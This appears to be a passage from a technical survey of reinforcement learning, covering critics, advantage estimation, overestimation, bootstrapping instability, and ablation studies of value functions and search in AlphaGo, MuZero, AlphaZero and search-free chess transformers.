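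A baseline can also increase the variance. If the rat subtracted 1 instead of 0.59, the variance would rise to 0.106. The state value V(s) is not quite the best baseline either. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) derives the baseline that minimizes variance, which is an average of the action values weighted by both the action probabilities and the squared size of ∇log π. For the rat, this baseline is 0.41 and gives a variance of 0.041. Designers still use V(s) because it is easier to learn and usually close enough. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives V(s) as the optimum by treating two dependent quantities as independent, and reports that V(s) gives almost the lowest possible variance.

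Subtracting V(s) from the return also gives a one-sample estimate of the advantage. V(s) is unknown, so the learner has to train a critic to estimate it.

### The temporal-difference error

A critic can do more than supply a baseline, because it can also estimate the part of the return that has not happened yet. True values obey the Bellman equations, which Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, state for the general case. One of them says that the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. After a single step, an agent can therefore estimate the action value as r + γV(s′), where s′ is the state it has reached. Subtracting the value of the state it left gives the temporal-difference error:

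δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If V is correct, δ equals the advantage on average. Advantage actor-critic uses δ to train both the actor and the critic. A positive δ raises the critic's estimate for the state the agent left and makes the action it took there more likely. The agent can make both changes immediately instead of waiting for the episode to end.

Suppose an agent starts a task with a 0.5 chance of success. Its first action raises the chance to 0.9, and its second leads to failure. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, with no discounting. With an accurate critic, the one-step credit is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 for the first action and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for the second. Without a critic, the agent can attempt the task several times and compare each final result with the group's average, as in GRPO. If half the attempts succeed, this failed attempt scores 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and both actions receive that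 score even though the first raised the chance of success.

The group method still gives the right update on average, but it needs many attempts to get there. Of all the attempts that begin with the same first action, 90 percent succeed and give it +0.5, while 10 percent fail and give it −0.5. The average is +0.4, which an accurate critic gives the first action every time. The −0.5 for the second action doesn't bias the update either, because using 0.5 instead of 0.9 as the baseline shifts the credit of every action in that state equally, and such shifts cancel out on average.

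### Generalised advantage estimation

The critic in the example was accurate, but suppose it had put the chance of success after the first action at 0.3 instead of the correct 0.9. The one-step credit for that action would be 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training would make a good action less likely. Collecting more episodes would not help until the critic improved. This kind of error is called bias, as opposed to variance, which averages out over many episodes.

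Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, gave designers a way to choose how far to rely on the critic. Their estimate of the advantage adds up the temporal-difference errors that follow an action, with smaller and smaller weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the one-step error remains. At λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the actual return minus V(sₜ), so the critic serves only as a baseline and cannot bias the result.

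In the example, the credit for the first action is its temporal-difference error plus λ times the next step's error. The table gives the average credit over many episodes that begin with this action, whose true advantage is 0.4.

| λ | Average credit, accurate critic | Average credit, wrong critic | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
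| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Lowering λ removes noise, but it also adds bias if the critic is wrong. A λ of 0.95 hardly differs from 1 here because the task has only two steps. In a longer task, an error 100 steps after the action has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so the credit depends mostly on the critic's estimates for the steps in between. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes how some recent training methods for language models therefore raise λ as episodes get longer.

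Discounting also reduces noise by giving less weight to distant rewards, but if the goal is to maximize the undiscounted total, it biases the gradient even when the critic is perfect. In experiments by Schulman and colleagues, learning to balance a pole on a moving cart was fastest with λ between 0.92 and 0.98, and a simulated two-legged robot learned to walk best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99. They found the bias at λ = 0 too large to be useful, though they noted that other researchers had made one-step methods work on smaller problems with careful tuning. Their results suggest that a learned critic can be accurate enough to replace the distant part of a return but not nearly all of it.

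They also updated the policy before the critic in each round. If they had updated the critic first and it fitted the latest episodes perfectly, every temporal-difference error would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from those episodes.

### Which agents keep their values after training

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of the most widely used actor-critic methods. It usually computes advantages as above and limits how much each update can gain by changing an action's probability. PPO uses the critic's output only to calculate the advantages. The agent chooses actions by running the policy network on the current state and sampling from the resulting probabilities. Deleting the critic after training would therefore not change the agent's actions, and designers normally discard it. Some critics could not run in ordinary use. For example, Wei and colleagues trained critics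 that received information hidden from the policy, including reference solutions to the maths problems it was trying to solve.

Unlike an actor-critic agent, a Q-learning agent has no separate policy, so it needs its learned values to choose actions. It trains an action value Q(s,a) towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. It acts by taking the action with the highest Q, apart from occasional random actions for exploration. The deep Q-network (DQN) learned in this way to outperform human players at a number of Atari games.

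Finding the action with the highest Q is easy when there are only a few joystick moves to compare, but hard when an action is a set of continuous quantities, such as the forces at a robot's joints. Some actor-critic methods solve this by training an actor to produce the action that the critic rates highest. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced one of them, TD3. The actor alone still selects the actions, but the critic has a larger part in training than in PPO because, besides scoring an action, it provides the slope of the score, which shows whether slightly more or less force would have scored higher.

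Soft actor-critic works similarly, but its policy is random, and it adds a reward bonus for varied actions. Its critic therefore estimates the expected return plus the expected bonus. The critic guides the actor's updates throughout training but does not have to run at deployment.

TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control, keeps its value function for planning. It considers many short sequences of actions, predicts their rewards with a learned model, and adds a value estimate for the state where each sequence ends. It then takes the first action of its chosen plan and plans again. The value estimate serves the same purpose as the leaf evaluation in AlphaZero's search.

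| Design | Use of the value in training | Use of the value after training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Measures advantages | None |
| TD3 and soft actor-critic | Shows the actor which actions to move towards | None needed |
| Q-learning | Supplies targets for earlier values and selects most actions | Selects the action |
| TD-MPC2 | Trains the policy and helps train the model | Scores the ends of planned sequences |

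Many actor-critic agents therefore represent expected values only while they are learning. PPO's critic, for example, passes the tests for a tokened expected value during training, but the deployed policy doesn't include it. PPO's success on a task can support the claim that expected values help an agent learn, but not the claim that the agent needs them to act. Success with Q-learning bears on both claims, because a Q-learning agent also uses its learned values to choose actions.

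The distinction matters less for the animals in Spurrett's argument, because they go on learning. An actor-critic agent that kept learning after deployment would also have to keep its critic. If the critic shares layers with the actor, as AlphaZero's value output does with its policy output, deleting the value output still leaves the layers that value training helped to form.

### Overestimation

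Critics tend to overrate actions when training takes the maximum of several noisy estimates. Murphy illustrates this with a choice between stopping with a reward of 0 and moving to a state with many actions, each with an average reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Stopping is better, but if the agent has tried ten of those actions once each, the best result will average about +1.4. Q-learning will use that lucky result to estimate the value of moving, which makes moving look better than stopping.

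Double Q-learning, the standard remedy for overestimated action values, keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the best action and the other to score it. If an action's estimate in one set is too high by chance, its estimate in the other will usually be lower.

The actor in an actor-critic method moves towards actions the critic rates highly, including those it overrates, so value estimates can become inflated even if the method never computes a maximum. Bootstrapping then passes the inflated values back to earlier states. Fujimoto and colleagues tested for this by comparing a critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy. The critic's estimates were clearly too high. A common version of double Q-learning, which uses an older copy of the critic for the second set of estimates, did not help because the policy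 changed so slowly that the two copies made nearly the same errors.

TD3 instead trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates as the target. This can make the values too low, but the actor avoids underrated actions, so underestimates spread less than overestimates. Removing this feature cut the average score of a simulated four-legged robot from 4,185 to 850, and that of a two-legged walker from 4,565 to 2,579. The score of a running "half-cheetah" rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793, so overestimation does not harm every task equally.

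### Instability from bootstrapping

Bootstrapping is safe if an agent stores a separate value for every state. Belomestny and colleagues show that each full round of updates for a fixed policy shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. Large problems have too many states for this, so the agent uses a neural network, a form of function approximation in which changing the estimate for one state also changes others. Many agents also learn off-policy, from data that a different policy produced, often an older version of their own. Combining bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the "deadly triad", can make values grow without limit.

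van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the problem with two states. A single weight w sets both values, w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. State 1 leads to state 2 and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose w is 1 and γ is 0.99. The target for state 1 is then 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which is above its current value, so training raises w. This also raises the value of state 2, and with it the target. If each update covers a tenth of the gap, w passes 11,000 after 100 updates. An agent that learned from its own visits would also update state 2, many times for each update to state 1, and those updates would bring w back down. Off-policy data may contain too few of them.

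van Hasselt and colleagues then trained many variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, no true value could exceed 100. Estimates passed that limit in 61 percent of runs with plain Q-learning, and often reached more than a million. None grew without bound, however, and most later fell back to plausible levels. The deadly triad seems to be a frequent source of bad values in deep networks but rarely a fatal one. Larger networks made the problem worse, although the researchers had expected them to behave more like a table with a separate entry for each state.

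The standard remedy is a target network, a copy of the critic that changes only slowly or at intervals and supplies the bootstrapped part of the target. The target then stays nearly still while the main network moves towards it. In the Atari experiments, the variants that bootstrapped from such a copy were the most stable. Using several real rewards before bootstrapping also helped. Murphy describes a newer approach that has a proof of convergence. It normalises the signals inside the critic and bounds the critic's final weights so that its output cannot grow indefinitely.

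Learning only from the current policy's actions, as PPO largely does, makes training mostly on-policy, but Plaat points out that on-policy training can diverge too. The actor can also contribute to divergence. When Fujimoto and colleagues held the policy fixed, the critic's values stabilized even without a target network, but they diverged when the policy kept learning from the critic. TD3 therefore updates its actor only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critics time to correct their errors before the actor learns from their values.

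Even a stable critic must learn from noisy targets that keep shifting as the policy improves. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) made this easier by dividing the range of possible values into bins and training the critic to predict a probability for each bin. The critic's estimate is the average of the bins' values, weighted by those probabilities, so it is still an expected value. On a large robotic manipulation task, this improved performance by 67 percent over predicting the value directly.

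### The cost of a second network

A critic for a simulated robot can be small. Schulman and colleagues used one with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units. But when the policy is a language model, adding a critic of the same size doubles the number of weights in training. Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics, for reasons that include saving memory, simplifying code and avoiding unreliable value estimates.

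The actor and critic can also share one network with separate outputs, which takes less computation than using two networks. The designer then has to balance two training signals of different sizes. Murphy cites an argument that separate networks can work better because the actor and critic need different features of the input.

The other option is to drop the critic and use the average result of several attempts at the same prompt as the baseline. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states that the baseline must be independent of the attempt being scored, given the prompt, to leave the average gradient unchanged. The average of the other attempts meets this condition. Including the attempt itself only scales the average gradient by (G − 1)/G for a group of G attempts, which a larger learning rate can offset. Dropping the critic saves the memory of a second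 network, but the learner has to attempt every prompt more than once.

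## Experiments that remove or replace parts of search agents

AlphaZero and MuZero each combine a policy, a value estimate and a search, so their strength alone does not show how much each part contributes. Researchers can investigate this with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part and measure how the results change. It matters whether they make the change before or after training, because the value estimate may already have shaped a trained policy.

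### AlphaGo's value network and its playouts

AlphaGo evaluated new positions in its search tree by averaging the result its value network predicted with the result of a playout, in which a fast, simple policy played the game to the end. In 2016 AlphaGo's developers switched off one evaluation or the other, held a tournament between the resulting programs, and computed Elo ratings from the games. A player rated 400 points above another should score about 91 percent against it.

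| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with value network and playouts | 2,890 |
| Search with playouts only | 2,416 |
| Search with value network only | 2,177 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |

Removing the value network lowered the program's rating by 474 points, so the complete program should score about 94 percent against the reduced one. Removing the playouts instead lowered the rating by 713 points. Playouts alone worked better than the value network alone, but the combination was far stronger than either. The developers thought the two methods complemented each other because the value network approximates the results of games between strong players, while a playout gives the exact result of a game between weak ones.

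Switching off AlphaGo's value network is an easier experiment to interpret than the same one on AlphaZero would be. AlphaGo's search used a policy network that had learned from human games, so switching off the value network didn't affect the policy, whereas AlphaZero's policy learns from searches that use values. Even without the value network, AlphaGo still averaged the results of the playouts below each move, and that average is also an expected value. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of learning values in advance.

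AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that came between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, dropped the playouts and relied on its learned value. The full program had a rating of 5,185, and its policy output alone had a rating of 3,055. With a gap of 2,130 points, the policy should win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The policy alone was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui, which had a rating of 3,144 on the same scale. Because the policy alone uses neither search nor values, this comparison can't show how much each contributes to the gap.

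### Removing search from MuZero

MuZero uses search to produce the targets that train its policy, to choose actions during training, which determines the situations it learns from, and to choose actions when the trained agent plays. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these uses by training five variants. Variants that did not use search to act sampled actions from their policy output.

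| Variant | Policy targets | Acting in training | Acting in tests | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One-step lookahead | Policy | Policy | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Policy | Policy | 68.5% |
| Data | One-step lookahead | Search | Policy | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Search | Policy | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Search | Search | 100% |

Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 percent and full MuZero gets 100 percent. The medians cover eight tasks, with ten training runs per variant on each. Three tasks were the video games Hero, Ms. Pac-Man, and Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze in every game. Two were Go on a 9×9 board and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that one wrong push can make unsolvable. In the other three, the agent controlled a simulated body. It had to make the body run in Cheetah, stand up in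 Humanoid, and swing a double pendulum upright and balance it in Acrobot. Acrobot gave a reward only when the pendulum reached that position.

The medians hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
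| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |

The last column shows how well an agent trained with search plays without it. On six of the eight tasks, the policy alone reached at least 87.7 percent of MuZero's score. The exceptions were Acrobot, where search at test time tripled the reward, and 9×9 Go, where it raised the share of wins against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, from 40 to 72 percent. The policy alone does not use values, so on the other six tasks the trained agent could do nearly as well without using its values to choose actions.

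Schrittwieser and colleagues found a similar contrast in the original MuZero. In Go, the trained program kept improving when it had up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as its searches in training. On the Atari games, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the policy alone played well. By the end of training on these games, the policy had apparently learned most of what search could add.

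Search was more important during training, and different tasks needed it for different reasons. In Sokoban, the Data variant never learned to solve puzzles, even though search chose its actions in training, because its policy learned only from one-step lookahead. In Acrobot, the Learn variant earned no reward. Hamrick and colleagues attributed this partly to a poor model, since the same variant earned rewards when they also trained its model to reconstruct the agent's observations. In Minipacman and Hero, the Data variant scored slightly higher than full MuZero, so deep search produced worse training targets there than one-step lookahead did.

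The policies still learned reasonably well when the researchers limited the search tree to two steps, even in Sokoban and Go. After the first step, choosing actions with the full selection rule instead of sampling them from the policy helped only in Go. Two steps are far too few to finish a game of Go, so such a shallow search depends almost entirely on the learned values of the positions where it stops.

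Every variant in the study by Hamrick and colleagues has a value function, so the study measures the benefit of planning. The One-Step variant predicts the reward and next state for each action, then adds the value of that state to the reward. Hamrick and colleagues say that a Q-function could replace this calculation. One-Step learns from values with almost no planning, and it scores 46.7 percent. Because no variant learns without values, the experiment can't show how much of that score, or of the gains from deeper search, depends on them.

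### Values for unfamiliar moves

Hamrick and colleagues also tested how well MuZero's values work without the policy to guide the search. In trained agents, they replaced the usual tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action one step ahead before looking further. Their version ignored the policy prior, kept the highest value it found instead of an average, and chose the action with the highest value. In one condition, the search used the real game simulator, so the value output was the only learned part it used.

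In Sokoban, performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search. With five simulations, the agent tries each of the game's five actions once and takes the one with the highest value. It did much worse this way than by following its policy. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that the values were unreliable for actions the policy rarely takes. The agent has few results to learn from for those actions, and taking the maximum favours overrated actions, as it does in Q-learning. MuZero's normal search mostly avoids these errors because the prior directs few simulations to unlikely actions.

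TD-Gammon played well by choosing the moves with the highest estimated value. It also chose moves this way during training, so if it overrated a move, it would play the move and correct the estimate based on what followed. MuZero always chose actions with the policy's help during training, and its values were not good enough to choose actions without the policy.

More search did not make up for inaccurate values. Across the seven tasks other than Go, giving trained agents 625 simulations per move instead of their usual 10 to 50 lowered their scores by a median of 4.7 percentage points. When the real simulator replaced the learned model, extra simulations raised scores by only about 2 points. In another experiment, Minipacman agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and were then tested on new ones. Search with the real simulator helped a little, most for agents that had seen few mazes, but their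 scores levelled off well below those of agents trained on the new kind of maze.

MuZero's learned model has a similar weakness. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned. Predictions one or two steps ahead were accurate, but errors grew with the length of the sequence and were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. These errors limit planning, because a search cannot find a better policy that its model underrates.

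Jinke He and colleagues then tried planning with and without the policy prior. To focus on the model, they replaced the value output at the ends of simulated lines with random playouts inside the model. Without the prior, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than planning with the true rules. With the prior, planning improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but never in Breakout.

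The Breakout result is a hint about what the value output contributes. MuZero played Breakout substantially better with its ordinary search, which uses the value output, than with its policy alone. When random playouts replaced the value output, search no longer had any advantage over the policy. He and colleagues did not run these two tests as a controlled comparison, and they cut the playouts off after a limited number of steps, so part of the difference may have other causes.

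### When the policy and the value disagree

AlphaZero is trained to predict the search's moves and the game's result, but its training does not require the two predictions to agree. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, looked for contradictions between them in tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check every legal position. Their AlphaZero agents soon learned to play optimally, but some of the agents' value predictions were badly wrong, including confident predictions of a loss in winning positions. In some of these positions, the policy output still gave the winning move the highest probability.

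The errors were largest in positions that the agent had rarely or never visited in training, as in MuZero. They did little harm to its play because the search seldom reached those positions. When it did, the policy and the exact results of finished games could outweigh a bad estimate. Grupen and colleagues looked for such positions in Connect Four by making trained agents play the move they rated worst at every turn. Across 100,000 games, this uncovered more than 50,000 late positions with seriously wrong values. An opponent could exploit such errors by steering the game into unusual positions.

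The researchers also measured the disagreement between the policy and the values directly. They converted the values of the positions after each move into probabilities, in proportion to eᵛ, and calculated how far these diverged from the search's probabilities. In Connect Four, the average divergence over the positions they had found was 0.975. This number is hard to interpret, because the conversion gives even losing moves substantial probabilities. If one of seven moves wins (v = 1) and the other six lose (v = −1), the formula gives the winning move a probability of only 55 percent, even when the values are perfect. If the search chose that move with certainty, the divergence would be about 0.59 despite complete agreement about the best move. Comparing the values with exact results, as Grupen and colleagues also did, gives firmer evidence of a problem.

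Two changes to training reduced the errors. The agents sometimes chose moves by value instead of by search, and they also trained on rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copies of positions where their estimates were least consistent. On the Connect Four positions, the average error fell from 2.36 to 1.29, on a scale where 4 is a completely confident prediction of the wrong winner. The agents learned the game at least as quickly as before. Having an agent choose some moves by value therefore seems to improve its values, which fits the history of TD-Gammon.

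### Learning values without tree search

The opposite experiment keeps the values and removes the policy and the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues did this on Ms. Pac-Man by replacing MuZero's policy and value outputs with a single output for action values, training the agent by Q-learning, and letting it act without search. They kept the network size and the amount of training the same. The new agent matched R2D2, then the best Q-learning program for Atari games, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score. The researchers suggested that search provides a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's noisy, biased targets. Values alone were enough to play Ms. Pac-Man well, but much of MuZero's score depended on combining them with search.

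Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) got a different result in board games. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, they trained a network that outputs only a value. To choose a move, the agent uses the rules to find the position after each legal move and evaluates each position. Suppose three moves lead to positions worth −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 to the opponent. They are worth 0.2, −0.1 and −0.5 to the player, so the agent picks the first move. It also uses the highest value, 0.2, as the training target for the current position. During training, it plays a random move 30 percent of the time so that it sees a variety of positions.

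They compared this agent with their own version of AlphaZero on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Perfect solvers exist for both games, so they could check every value and move against the correct answer. The two methods used the same network body and trained on the same number of positions with the same number of updates. AlphaZero's searches ranged from 32 to 512 simulations per move.

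| Game | Score against AlphaZero with 512 simulations | Network evaluations per move, value-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | −0.09 | 7 at most |
| Hex (7×7) | +0.38 | 49 at most |

The score is the average result, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The value-only agent was slightly weaker in Connect Four and clearly stronger in Hex. Hex has no draws, so a score of +0.38 means winning about 69 percent of games. The value-only agent also trained much faster, taking about two hours in Connect Four compared with two days for AlphaZero with 512 simulations, although the runs used different machines.

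The value-only agent's estimates were closer to the correct values than AlphaZero's in both games, partly because the two networks learn to predict different things. AlphaZero learns to predict the results of its own games, including the effects of its mistakes. The value-only agent always trains towards the value of the best available move, which is closer to the definition of a correct value. To test whether the better estimates also improved play, Boige and colleagues kept AlphaZero's policy and search but replaced its values with the value-only agent's. The program then made fewer mistakes against the perfect solver in both games, at every number of simulations tested.

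This swap is the cleanest evidence in these studies that the quality of a value function affects play, because it changed only the values at the ends of the simulated lines and kept the policy, the search rules and the number of simulations the same. It shows the benefit of better values over worse ones. AlphaZero's original values might already have provided most of the benefit of using a value function at all.

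Surprisingly, this simple method succeeded even though it combines all three ingredients of the deadly triad, and none of the 20 training runs on either game diverged. Boige and colleagues suggest that alternating turns may help. If the network overrates a position for one player, the error makes the previous position look too bad for the other, so errors may partly cancel as they pass back through the game instead of building up. A single-player game like Ms. Pac-Man has no such alternation. The researchers have not tested this explanation directly.

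In Othello and 9×9 Go, the value-only agent improved steadily throughout training but remained weaker than MiniZero, a published set of AlphaZero agents, which used 200 simulations per move. The value-only agent evaluates every legal move once and cannot give more computation to promising ones. When Boige and colleagues used its values in MiniZero's search, MiniZero became stronger in both games. MiniZero's networks came from a separate training project, so the learning method may not explain the whole improvement. The experiment still suggests that the agent was weaker in these larger games because of how it used its values.

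Search thus seems less necessary for learning good values than for using them in a complicated position. Hamrick's breadth-first agents also chose actions by value but failed badly, probably because they were trained differently. The value-only agent compares all its legal moves at every turn during training, so it often plays the moves it overrates and has a chance to correct their values.

### Rewards that arrive only at the end

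Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested whether AlphaZero can learn perfect play in board games, where the only reward comes at the end and a single mistake can change which player should win. They used Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

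Over 60 games against itself, AlphaZero agreed with a perfect Connect Four solver on 78.5 percent of moves, and it usually made its first mistake within two or three moves. The solver also scores quicker wins higher, but AlphaZero's training does not reward speed, so some of these mistakes may have been harmless. Chomp is a stricter test because a move either keeps a forced win or loses it. AlphaZero agreed with the solver on 60.9 percent of moves on a 9×10 board and 47.4 percent on a 10×11 board, and its first move was always a mistake.

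AlphaZero played perfectly in the example games on square Chomp boards, where the first player has a simple way to win. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other side. No rule this simple is known for rectangular boards in general. The reward is equally distant on both kinds of board, so distance to the reward cannot fully explain the failure on rectangular boards.

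Kong and colleagues suspected that mistakes in self-play corrupted what the agent learned. If a player in a lost position wins because the opponent blunders, AlphaZero labels that position as a win. This happened in 14.4 percent of the lost positions in its Connect Four games, but in only 3 to 4 percent of those on the two rectangular Chomp boards, where play was further from perfect. So wrong labels alone do not explain the difference between the games.

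The researchers then also trained the policy on the solver's best moves, leaving the search and the value targets unchanged. Agreement with the solver rose to 84.9 percent in Connect Four, 94.8 percent on the 9×10 Chomp board and 100 percent on the 10×11 board. On the 10×11 board, agreement was only 82.9 percent in positions reached by random moves, so even this agent had learned the game mainly in its usual lines of play. In Connect Four, the share of lost positions that the losing side went on to win rose to 17.4 percent, even though the moves improved.

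A better policy alone fixed much of AlphaZero's play. Its values may still have been inadequate, because the solver supplied the knowledge that search would otherwise have had to get from accurate values. A matching experiment would use the solver's exact values for the value output and let the policy learn from search. If the policy then improved just as much, inaccurate values would be the likely cause of the original failure.

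### The missing experiment

These researchers removed a learned value function and measured the drop in performance only in Go, using a program that had already finished training. The swaps in Connect Four, Hex, Othello and 9×9 Go show that search benefits from more accurate values. Using search to choose moves helped in Go, Othello and Acrobot, and using it during training also helped in Sokoban and Ms. Pac-Man. On most of the video games and simulated bodies, a trained policy could act without search or a value function, but how much values contributed to training that policy remains unknown.

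None of these studies trained an agent like AlphaZero or MuZero from the start with its usual policy and search but no learned value. Such an experiment would need two reduced agents. The first would have no value output and would evaluate new positions by playouts, or only by the rewards it had already found. The second would train a value output as usual but not use it in search. The second agent is needed because learning to predict values also shapes the layers shared with the policy. If it played as well as the full agent, the values would be useful mainly for training those layers. If it played no better than the first agent, the whole benefit would come from using the values in search.

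The comparison would also have to give all the agents the same computing time, since a playout may take hundreds of moves while a value network needs only one evaluation. It should include tasks that differ in how many moves it takes to reach a reward. In tic-tac-toe, a search can reach the end of the game, so a learned value should add little. In Ms. Pac-Man, points arrive every few steps and might be enough to guide a shallow search. In Go or Sokoban, a search with neither values nor playouts would almost never reach a reward, so its policy would have almost nothing to learn from. Playouts would provide a signal in Go, where any sequence of moves eventually produces a winner, but random pushes rarely solve a Sokoban puzzle. Removing the learned value would therefore probably reduce performance the most in Sokoban.

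## Chess networks that play without search

AlphaZero uses its value estimates mainly in its search, so it is hard to remove either without damaging the other. Chess programs that play without search avoid this problem. They run a network on the current position, or once for each legal move, and pick a move from the outputs without building a tree of continuations. Researchers can train the same kind of network either to estimate values or to copy good moves, and then compare how well the programs play.

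### Learning values or moves from Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on a large scale in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They downloaded 10 million games from the website Lichess and extracted about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16, which searches ahead and scores positions with its own small network, spent 50 milliseconds on each position and another 50 on each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion move evaluations, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish 8,864 days.

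Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted a score of c into a win percentage with the formula 100/(1 + e^(−0.00368c)), so a one-pawn lead becomes 59 percent and a three-pawn lead becomes 75 percent. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on three targets. Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, which Stockfish rates at 62, 61 and 8 percent.

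| Target | Training examples from this position | How the trained network picks a move |
|---|---|---|
| Action value | A is worth 62%, B 61%, C 8% | Estimates the value of each legal move and takes the highest |
| State value | The position is worth about 62% | Estimates the value of the position after each legal move and takes the worst one for the opponent |
| Best move (behavioural cloning) | The move is A | Takes the move with the highest probability |

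The action-value network receives the position and a move, so it estimates the move's value without being given the resulting position. With the state-value network, the program uses the rules to make each legal move, then runs the network on the resulting position. Both methods need about 30 network runs per decision, one for each legal move, while the cloned network needs one. The value networks predict a probability distribution over value bins and use its mean, as do the critic networks of Farebrother and colleagues.

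The networks could not have played well by memorising positions. About 15 percent of the positions in a set of test games also appeared in the training data, but most of these came from the opening.

### Playing strength

The researchers held a tournament in which each pair of agents played 400 games. They entered their own action-value networks, as well as AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same principles as AlphaZero.

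| Agent | How it chooses | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Values only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Values only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Search, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Network with 9 million parameters | Action values | 2025 | 88.9% |
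| Network with 270 million parameters | Action values | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Search | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest action-value network was about as strong as Leela's policy. It was 412 Elo points below its teacher, Stockfish, so it should score about 9 percent against it.

The "values only" versions of AlphaZero and Leela still look one move ahead, because they evaluate the position after every legal move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes this as emulating a search of depth one. Playing by values beat playing by policy by 215 points in AlphaZero and 126 in Leela, but these gaps combine the advantages of using a different output, evaluating the position after each move, and running the network about 30 times as often.

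Full search added another 478 Elo points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. Leela's 400-simulation search took 116 milliseconds per move, about the same as the 117 for comparing values one move ahead, which was slow because the researchers evaluated the legal moves one after another instead of together. With a 440-point advantage, the searching version should score about 93 percent against the version that looks one move ahead. Boige and colleagues also found in Othello and Go that the same values can produce much stronger play in a search than in a direct comparison of moves.

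Comparisons between the programs are less exact than comparisons within each one, because the programs differ in architecture, training and input. AlphaZero and Leela receive the history of the game, while the networks trained on Stockfish receive only the current position.

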